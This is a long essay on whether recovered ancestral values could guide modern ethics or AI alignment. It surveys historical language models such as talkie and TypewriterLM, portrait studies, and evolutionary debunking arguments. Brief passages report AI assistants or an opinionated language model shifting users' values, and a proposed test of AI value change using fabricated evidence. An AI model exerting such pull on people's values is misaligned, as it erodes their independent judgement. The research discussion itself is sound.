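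Some older values may also have persisted while people traded them off differently. Ranalli suggests that farmers gave up some autonomy in return for a secure harvest and a lord's protection, while aristocrats took risks to remain autonomous. If modern people have more autonomy and more security because states protect them, some of the change in their behaviour reflects better options. As with Ana and Ben's choices under scarcity, we can't tell from behaviour alone how much their values changed.

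### Commerce and the change before industry

Trading cities are a problem for Morris's theory because they were unusually egalitarian for their time. He argues that classical Athens and medieval Venice used trade to get more energy than ordinary farming societies, and so developed some modern values early. Ranalli replies that Morris doesn't explain how spices in Venice or imported potash in Athens would make people favour equality. A simpler explanation is that merchants benefit from social mobility, free discussion and laws that bind the powerful.

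Enke's study of folklore linked trade to trust, and the ultimatum games linked it to higher offers. Both findings support Ranalli. But commerce doesn't reliably produce equality. Athenians and Venetians both bought and sold slaves, and Athens excluded women from politics. If commerce matters as much as Ranalli thinks, a Venetian merchant and a peasant on the mainland may have had different values even though they lived at the same time and neither used fossil fuels.

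Values may also have changed within one country before it industrialized. In *Psychological origins of the Industrial Revolution*, Baumard (2018) argues that the English had become richer than any earlier people, and that this made them more patient, optimistic and trusting, and less materialistic. People with these traits would be more willing to spend years on an invention that might fail. He bases the argument on life history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, which predicts that people plan further ahead when resources are plentiful and death rates are low.

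This would give England different baselines in 1550 and 1750. It would also mean that people had inherited a flexible rule, like the conditional values Dearnaley describes, that produced different preferences as conditions improved. Baumard agrees with Manheim that abundance changes what people want, but expects it to shift their preferences in a common direction.

In a reply published with Baumard's article, Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann used data collected over time to test his proposal that wealth changed people's psychology, which then led to innovation. They found limited support for it, and some evidence that living standards and innovation each helped to raise the other. If innovation was already making people richer, the timing can't show that preferences changed first. Nobody surveyed the English of 1700 about how patient or trusting they were, so any test needs an indirect measure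 of their psychology.

### Measuring values in books and plays

Historical psychology aims to find such measures. Its advocates include the psychologists Mohammad Atari and Joseph Henrich, who regard old texts and artworks as a kind of fossil record of the mind. The simplest method is to list words associated with a trait and count how often they appear in each period. Another method represents each word as a position in a mathematical space, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. In American texts from around 1910, for example, Chinese surnames were close to words such as "barbaric", but by 1990 they were closer to words such as "inhibited". Researchers can also label some passages by hand and train a program to label the rest.

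*How to Develop Reliable Instruments to Measure the Cultural Evolution of Preferences* describes a study of English and French plays. Expressions of concern for others became more common before each country's revolution, and higher living standards predicted the increase. That fits Baumard's view that values changed before industrialization. But playwrights wrote for people who could get to a theatre, and what audiences enjoy watching may differ from how they want to live.

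Changes in the kind of text that survives can also look like changes in psychology. One study found that words such as "analysis" and "determine" became more common in English books after 1850, while words about feelings declined. People may have come to value reason more, or libraries may have acquired more technical books. Words change meaning too. An eighteenth-century writer who called someone "condescending" might have meant it as praise, but a program that used the modern meaning would count it as an insult.

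### Reading trust from portraits

Portraits provide evidence that doesn't depend on words. People who commission portraits can choose to look stern, friendly or grand, and their choices may reflect which impressions they and their audience admired. In 2020 Lou Safra, Nicolas Baumard and others reported that faces in European portraits had come to look more trustworthy over several centuries. Their largest collections contained 1,962 portraits from the National Portrait Gallery in London and 4,106 from an online art gallery.

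They used one program to estimate how much each facial muscle is contracted and a second to convert these estimates into a trustworthiness score. The second program had learned to do this from computer-generated faces that another team had adjusted to look more or less trustworthy to modern viewers. It ignores clothes, hair and background, which might lead a human viewer to judge a sitter by the reputation of the period.

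One possible flaw was that later portraits included more middle-class sitters, who might have cared more about looking trustworthy than aristocrats did. Guillou, Safra and Baumard (*Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust*, 2023) therefore studied only European sovereigns and their spouses. They first checked whether the program gave women and younger people higher scores, as modern viewers do. With 421 portraits, it failed this check, so they stopped as planned. They then calculated that they needed at least 750 portraits, searched more widely and collected 966 usable faces, painted between 1371 and 1999.

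The larger sample passed the check. Its trustworthiness scores rose by about 0.18 every 114 years, a rate that would add 0.64 over four centuries. That is a little less than half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual portraits differ. A second collection, of 2,291 portraits from the Palace of Versailles dated between 1483 and 1938, showed no change over time.

The check shows that the program shares some of the biases of modern viewers, but not that its scores measure how much a society valued trust. To test that, researchers would need portraits from places where they knew from other evidence how much people trusted one another. Painters may also have changed how they drew mouths for artistic reasons, which would affect the scores just as a change in what sitters wanted would. In a 2022 comment on the original study, Rory Spanton and Olivia Guest asked whether the method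 automates physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

Studying only sovereigns avoids the problem of changing social class but leaves out everyone else. Even if the scores are valid, a rise would show that kings and queens wanted to look more trustworthy, not whether trust among their subjects had changed.

### Language models trained on old texts

Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, propose a more ambitious method using language models, which learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers could train a model only on text from one past society, then give it the surveys and experiments they give to living people. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their term for these simulated participants, "faux individuals".

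Varnum points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that when researchers used ChatGPT to simulate participants in 70 large survey experiments, the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. He hopes that models trained on old texts could similarly stand in for Romans, Vikings or medieval Persians, though he expects researchers to begin with the last 100 to 150 years. But a high correlation for modern people doesn't show that the method works for people in the past, because ChatGPT learned from an enormous amount of modern writing, including writing about psychology experiments.

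Researchers can take a shortcut by giving a modern model extra training on old texts. ProgressGym, a 2024 project on AI and moral progress, produced 18 models this way, covering the thirteenth to the twenty-first centuries. It did so to test whether AI systems could follow and predict changes in human values. But extra training doesn't erase what a model has already learned. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out in *History LLMs* that neither a modern model nor a modern historian can study the Munich Agreement of 1938 without knowing that war followed.

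A historical language model avoids this by training only on text written before a chosen date. One early prototype, GPT-1914, was trained on 26.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from books published between 1880 and 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that GPT-1914 was less coherent than a modern commercial model but much better at reproducing the style of the period.

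Several larger models followed, with more parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their own, TypewriterLM, in *A Language Model from 1913* and compare it with others on easy school science questions. Random guessing would get about 25% of them right.

| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters | Correct answers |
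|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Victorian Britain, 1837–1899 | 0.3 billion | 34% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie-1930 | English, up to 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the historical models, because some questions concern things people learned after the models' source texts were written. When talkie's developers removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and a similar modern model shrank by about half. Transcription errors also hold the models back. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.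 Simple cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

### How the present leaks in

Choosing a cutoff date is not enough to keep later knowledge out, because an old book may have a modern introduction or a library may have recorded its date wrongly. Although talkie's developers filtered out text from after 1930, an earlier version correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and described his laws. The current version can still give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

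Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by giving models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measuring how probable the wording was under each model. Historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff dates, while a modern model's probabilities stayed about the same across the whole period. This shows that the cutoff affects what a model has learned. But leaked values are harder to detect than leaked facts. A reader who would notice that a mention of the United Nations is too late for 1913 could still miss a modern opinion about how to treat servants.

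Modern values can also enter a model when developers train it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one modern AI model to grade talkie's answers and another to produce practice conversations with it. The grader's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during training. The developers acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version came to answer in numbered lists like those on websites. If the grader also gave higher ratings to answers that were kind or cautious by modern standards, talkie would make people in 1930 seem more like us than they were.

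Luo and colleagues took more care. They accepted an answer for training only if all its words, apart from a short list of common ones, appeared in the old passage it came from. But they still used a modern model to help write the first thousand questions and select examples. Restricting words also doesn't fully restrict opinions, since an editor can change what a passage recommends by leaving out half of it.

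### Whose words survive

Even with a perfect cutoff, the surviving texts would not represent the whole population. In the 1640s, only about 30% of Englishmen and 10% of Englishwomen could sign their names, and far fewer left writing that survives. Varnum suggests adjusting a model's answers using what psychologists know about the effects of social class today, which assumes that class had similar effects in the past. Even if poor people now trust strangers less than rich people do, that may not have been true in a village where the poor depended on their neighbours and the rich had enemies.

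Later readers also decided what to preserve. Mike Kestemont and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about a third of medieval European heroic and chivalric stories have disappeared entirely, along with roughly nine in ten of the manuscripts. Copyists had preferences, so the surviving books are less likely to be a fair sample than if losses had been random. Suppose half the books of some period praised obedience and half mocked it, and copyists preserved 30% of the first kind and 3% of the second. Then 91% of the surviving books would praise obedience. Göttlich and colleagues describe a further problem raised by the researcher Ahmad: some archives and languages are far more likely than others to be digitized.

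The language model TypewriterLM was trained on an uneven sample of written records. Almost 98% of its 54 billion tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries. Records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, include the words of servants, shopkeepers and thieves, but make up only 0.07%. Most of the text dates from 1800 to 1900, when Britain was already industrializing. Although its sources begin in 1700, the model is therefore poor evidence of what English people valued before industrialization.

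Earlier periods may not have left enough text for this method. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish written before 1918, large enough to train models from scratch. The best-known machine-readable collection of Polish from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries has 13.5 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter, so this collection would support a model with 675,000 parameters, about one twenty-thousandth the size of talkie.

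China may be a better place to look, since it has a vast pre-industrial literature. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a knowledge cutoff. But Classical Chinese was the written language of scholars and officials, and most farmers couldn't read it.

For these reasons, Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that the models represent surviving archives rather than past minds or populations. He distinguishes claims about texts, about public discussion and about whole populations, which need progressively stronger evidence. A model might show that sermons of the 1840s often condemned idleness. Showing that most educated people discussed idleness in those terms would require more evidence, and showing that most people thought it wrong would require much more.

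### Checking a model against the dead

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far of whether models can write as people did in the past. It contains 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Some ask a model to fill in a missing phrase, and others ask what a particular sort of person would have said. One asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would have described Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The historian had written that Indians themselves led the way, whereas a colonial report of 1882 credited Macaulay.

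When models wrote their own answers, the commercial model GPT-5.6 scored highest on the harder writing questions, with 71.7, and the conversational version of talkie scored 32.9. Underwood and colleagues had set the scale so that genuine passages from the period would average 90. Modern models tended to exaggerate the differences between past and present, for example by filling dialogue with "thee" and "thou" or making women too pious, so their answers about Victorian values would be close to caricature.

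The test also compared the probabilities each model assigned to genuine and wrong answers. Talkie did best, giving the highest probability to the genuine answer in 39.5% of the fill-in questions, compared with 10.8% for a modern model more than five times its size. These probabilities would be more useful for reconstructing values, because they could show how common an opinion was as well as whether someone might have held it. But Underwood and colleagues found no model good enough at this to provide a firm basis for research.

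A model could also obscure disagreement by reporting only its most probable answer. If 60% of the relevant texts approved of a custom and 40% condemned it, such a model would give the approving answer every time, and hundreds of simulated people would seem unanimous. The historian Benjamin Breen, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, describes these models as simulating a collectivity instead of a single person. The equilibrium claim depends on how much the members of that collectivity agreed.

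Researchers can't settle this with surveys from the time, because regular national opinion polls began only in the 1930s, just after talkie's cutoff. Modern models do poorly even on periods with survey data. *ChronoCulture* (2026) reports one model's estimates of how the importance people attach to religion changed between survey years. The model underestimated the change in the United States, overestimated it in South Korea, predicted none in Australia although opinion had shifted, and got the direction wrong in India. It had learned from modern text, so a historical model might do better, but for most of the past there are no survey answers to check its estimates against.

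Without a check, people may accept whatever a model tells them. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Britain and the United States how much people value being kind, honest and good today, and how much people valued this a century ago. On average, participants thought people had valued these things more in the past, a common belief that earlier survey evidence doesn't support. They then predicted the moral judgements of either talkie or a modern model and talked to it, as part of a session of about 20 minutes.

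The share of participants who thought people valued morality less today than a century ago fell from 61% to 40% among those who used talkie, and from 54% to 50% among those who used the modern model. The researchers had prepared talkie's judgements in advance, favouring the position it took most often. They say that talking to such a model can't establish what people in 1930 believed, though some participants changed their minds about that generation after talking to one trained on some of its books.

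## Whether an ancestral baseline would have moral authority

Using ancestral values as a moral standard requires them to have authority over people who no longer hold them, but using them as evidence or as a check on manipulated preferences does not. Suppose researchers could recover ancestral values in full, and learned that Pleistocene mothers always slept beside their babies and thought it cruel not to. A doctor could treat this as evidence about human needs and test whether modern babies do better with a parent close by. A critic of advertising could use it as a check on manipulated preferences. If parents began to want separate nurseries only after furniture companies promoted them, the contrast with the past would be a reason to examine what the companies had done. Someone else could use it as a moral standard and say that parents who put a baby in another room do wrong, whatever the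 doctor's tests show.

### Defining human values by their origin

The most direct argument for giving an ancestral baseline moral authority is that "human values" means the values people evolved to have. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defends this definition partly because it comes with a theory of error, which predicts when people's evolved responses will mislead them. A thirsty traveller who runs toward a mirage is responding sensibly to a sight that normally means water. Dearnaley thinks people make a similar mistake when they feel they owe something to an AI system. The sense of fairness evolved among creatures that look after their own survival, and the best anyone could do with such creatures was to make them allies. Engineers could in principle build an AI that wants nothing for itself. Dearnaley therefore regards giving such an AI moral weight as an error, and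 a dangerous one if it leads people to hand power to an AI that isn't safe.

One reader replied that "a sentient being's suffering matters, full stop", and would not want to lose that intuition even if evolutionary theory counted it as an error. Biologists may be able to show that a response no longer helps people reproduce, but that wouldn't show the response is mistaken.

In the essay, Dearnaley doesn't claim moral authority for evolved intuitions. Dearnaley sets aside whether any moral claim is true, and mostly uses "should" as shorthand for what humans tend to judge right. An AI could use this definition to predict what most people will approve of, but it gives a person who disagrees no reason to go along. Dearnaley also leaves open what to do if 2 to 4% of people (160 to 320 million out of eight billion) turn out to have genes that give them different values.

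Commenters also objected that evolution gives people conflicting values. Ambition and the wish to dominate are human values too, so an AI that copied us might be dangerous. Shared genetics can produce different blood types, and might also produce different ethical types. Commenters further argued that evolutionary psychology tends to favour loyalty to one's own tribe, whereas concern for all humanity is "a late and strange development".

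Dearnaley accepted that tribal loyalty made sense on the savannah, but answered that in a world with nuclear weapons, the intelligent course is to treat the whole species as the tribe. A commenter pointed out that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's answer also relies on a standard that doesn't come from evolution, the good of the species. Natural selection rarely favours a trait because it benefits the species, and in Dearnaley's own example, a beaver's dam serves the family that built it. The badness of extinction is a good reason for humanity to act as one tribe, but that reason doesn't depend on how people lived on the savannah.

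Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, start from a similar view of evolution but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think biological and cultural evolution fitted human values to short-term survival and tribal cohesion, not to large societies with powerful technology, so developers shouldn't train AI to copy whatever people prefer. They would require AI to be competent, factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law, and let it adapt to local values within those limits. The rule of law, at least, has no ancestral version, because they define it as binding the state as well as its citizens.

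### Survival as a reason

Robin Hanson gives a reason to want adaptive values that doesn't depend on whether those values are good. In *Our Big Oops* he writes that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who hopes to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. Suppose two communities, each with 10,000 people, want to keep their languages alive. Couples in the first have 1.5 surviving children on average, and couples in the second have three. If nobody joins or leaves, after ten generations the first community will have about 560 people and the second about 577,000.

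This is an argument about means, and it applies only to people whose aims depend on their descendants. A mathematician who wants a theorem to last can rely on other people's children, and celibate monastic orders have lasted for centuries by recruiting. Adapting can also defeat its own purpose. If the first community could grow only by switching to its neighbours' language, its lineage would survive without the language it was supposed to preserve.

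The argument doesn't support ancestral values either, because survival depends on fitting present and future conditions. Hanson suspects that the modern return to forager ways is part of the problem, since it may be lowering fertility. He also writes that bringing back poverty, war and disease might help make cultures adaptive again, but he calls the costs "obviously severe", a judgement that requires some standard other than adaptation.

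*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, tests whether anyone regards reproductive success as good in itself. It describes an offer to kill you and turn your atoms into something that would spread your genes as effectively as possible. If you ultimately cared about genetic success, you could hardly get a better offer, but most people would presumably find it abhorrent. By contrast, the writer would gladly be replaced by something that pursued the writer's considered values just as effectively. Hanson could accept all of this, since he recommends survival as a way of getting other things. The example counts only against people who turn his warning into a theory of what is good.

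### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Some philosophers argue that the evolutionary origin of a value is a reason to trust it less. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses this idea against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
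2. If realism is true, some truths about value don't depend on what anyone values, even after reflection.
3. A realist must say either that selection's influence had no relation to those truths or that it had one.
4. If it had none, only an extraordinary coincidence could have made people's values true, so most of them are probably mistaken.
5. If it had one, the relation must be that ancestors who grasped the truths left more descendants.
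6. Science has a better explanation of why people hold their values, and it doesn't mention truths about value.
7. Realism therefore leads either to deep scepticism or to a bad scientific theory.

To support the first premise, Street cites judgements common to many cultures, such as the judgement that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those that have helped them. If people had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, they would probably think differently about infanticide. On Street's account, people inherit unreflective pulls toward some actions rather than finished moral judgements, and culture and reasoning then modify those pulls. She admits that the details of the evolutionary story are speculative.

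One objection to the fourth premise is that people can correct their values by thinking about them. Street compares unguided evolution to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She argues that moral reasoning can't correct the course as a compass would, because people can test a value only against their other values, and if selection has distorted all of those, the test is distorted too.

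The better explanation in the sixth premise is that ancestors who felt they should care for their children did care for them, and so had more surviving children. This explanation works whether or not the feeling was correct. It can also explain the deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than insiders, which many people now reject. A realist who thinks selection led people to the truth has trouble explaining why selection also produced that tendency.

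If Street is right, a value's close fit with the ancestral environment is a reason to trust it less, because the more completely selection explains why people hold a value, the less their holding it is evidence that it is correct. Suppose someone who reflects carefully has an 80% chance of accepting a moral rule if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Her acceptance then favours the rule's truth by 4 to 1. Now add a 50% chance that selection has made her accept the rule whether or not it is true. She will accept a true rule 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, so the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. If the chance is 90%, the ratio is less than 1.1 to 1. Street would probably think even this example overstates the evidence, because it treats reflection as independent of selection.

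The argument does not favor modern values over ancestral ones. A preference that came from advertising is no more likely to be true than one that evolved on the savannah. Street points out that any good causal explanation of what people value creates the same problem for a realist, whether or not it involves Darwin.

### Replies to the dilemma

Realists have defended the idea that selection led people toward moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that this idea is less implausible than most philosophers assume, because the three main objections to it are flawed. It seems most plausible if moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about what helps people cooperate, since noticing those could have helped our ancestors survive. Street objects that realists would still have to explain how people came to know which natural facts are the moral ones.

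Other realists, including the philosopher David Enoch, argue that evolved moral beliefs tend to be true even if no ancestor detected moral truths, because survival is generally good and selection favoured beliefs that promote it. The weakness is that they assume survival is good, a belief selection would have produced whether or not it was true. But it is hard to see how anyone could defend a moral belief without assuming another. If one of the realist replies works, ancestral values regain some weight as evidence, though realists would still have to separate the reliable values from unreliable ones such as hostility to strangers.

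Street herself responds by giving up realism. On one version of anti-realism she describes, a judgement about what a person has reason to do is true if it would survive scrutiny in light of that person's other values. The influence of natural selection then does not undermine these judgements, because it only supplied some of the values people start with. People can still be wrong. For example, a man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse is mistaken if he would drop the idea after thinking it through.

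This version preserves many evolved values but gives our ancestors no authority over us, because each person's own values determine what that person has reason to do. If raiding the next valley really fit a Pleistocene hunter's values but conflicts with a modern nurse's, she has no reason to defer to him. He may also have had no reason to listen to her, which many people will find harder to believe.

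### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) applies these arguments to the question of which values AI should follow. It begins with someone who believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to a debunking argument, learning that natural selection caused our moral beliefs undermines our reasons for holding them in the same way.

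If such an argument discredited all moral values at once, nobody could say what an AI should pursue. Dale and Saad consider arguments against particular values more plausible. Philosophers have used such arguments against retribution, for example, and against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's good. An AI that followed ancestral values might therefore follow many of the values that are easiest to debunk.

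Developers can't avoid the issue by telling an AI to do whatever people want, since people may want it to take the origins of their values into account. Anti-realists can't fully avoid it either. Suppose morality is whatever people would accept if they reflected with full information, and a woman believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning how the belief evolved would lead her to drop it, then evidence about how it evolved counts against it, even though morality depends on her attitudes.

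Even so, Dale and Saad don't want AI systems to act readily on debunking arguments. An AI that learned to reject tribal loyalty might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. They think an AI that changes its values too little is safer than one that changes them too much. They propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only if a majority, or perhaps all, agreed. To test it, researchers could give the members made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad, then have them vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget.

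This caution gives some priority to existing values, but it wouldn't justify installing ancestral ones. Replacing an AI's present values with those of Pleistocene foragers would be the kind of drastic change that Dale and Saad want to prevent.

### Values that change with the world

Another position is that ancestral values may have been right for the people who held them but have no priority now. Rules about sharing meat or avenging a killing helped people with a particular way of life, and different conditions may call for different rules. People also learn, and their values can change as a result. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people value in ways they couldn't have foreseen. Holding people to their earlier values could keep them from having those experiences. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks a rational person should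 give weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. This gives her own past values some influence, but the argument doesn't extend to her ancestors, who are not her past selves.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens if AI assistants hold people to their past preferences while society changes. They represent values as positions in a mathematical space. *V* is a person's values, *M* is her assistant's model of them, and *E* is the set of values that would work best in current conditions. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant:

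*rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)*

*rate of change of M = λ(V − M)*

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull on the person, *w* is how fast she adapts to society, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its model. The assistant learns from what she used to value, so its influence pulls her back toward the past. If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind it by a constant distance:

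*person's lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)*

With the researchers' default values of *w* = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, and a speed of 0.002 per step, the lags are:

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Person's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

A stronger pull always leaves the person further behind. She may not notice, because the assistant is only 0.02 behind her in every case. People in the model rely less on an assistant whose values differ from their own, but with the default settings and a gap of 0.02, she would still use it about 99.8% of the time. In a simulation of one sudden, extreme change in society, people with a weak pull recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull remained badly adapted and kept relying on their assistants.

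An assistant that updates quickly does much less harm. When α is 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the person's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. An ancestral baseline would never update, so its λ would be zero. If α is 0.1, the same equations imply that the person's values will then change only a third as fast as society does, so she will fall further behind for as long as society keeps changing.

But the model gives no reason to think older values deserve less weight, because it assumes that *E* is where people ought to be going and so counts anything that slows them down as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to earlier preferences might sometimes protect people. If a society came to accept slavery, a stubborn abolitionist would count as badly adapted under the model.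 The remedy Tomašev and colleagues propose, which reduces the assistant's pull whenever a person is far from *E*, would help weaken her resistance.

In the model, everyone also has an assistant with the same settings, and nobody is born or dies. It therefore describes change within one generation, not over the hundreds of generations since the Pleistocene.

### Manipulation and needs

The abolitionist would have some use for a record of what her society used to believe. If opinion shifted soon after slave traders bought the newspapers, the record would help her show that something other than reflection had changed people's minds. AI makes such checks more important. In a 2023 experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy.

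Values from the distant past are a poor baseline for checking whether an AI has changed what people value. Nobody in the Pleistocene wanted to vote or learn to read, so the check would flag much of what modern people care about. It would be more useful to compare people with themselves a month earlier, or with similar people who hadn't used the AI. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the change was bad. In a 2024 study, for example, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

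We can also compare what people want in general with what they reward in the moment. Kazeev and Phan point out that people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. People can discover this conflict in themselves without knowing anything about their ancestors.

The distant past is more useful as evidence about needs, especially those that depend on parts of human biology that have changed little. Early people could have had these needs without agreeing with one another, having consistent preferences or even valuing what they needed. Researchers can also test whether living people have the same needs. If babies turn out to sleep better beside a parent, parents have a reason to keep them close, even if Pleistocene mothers slept apart from their babies.
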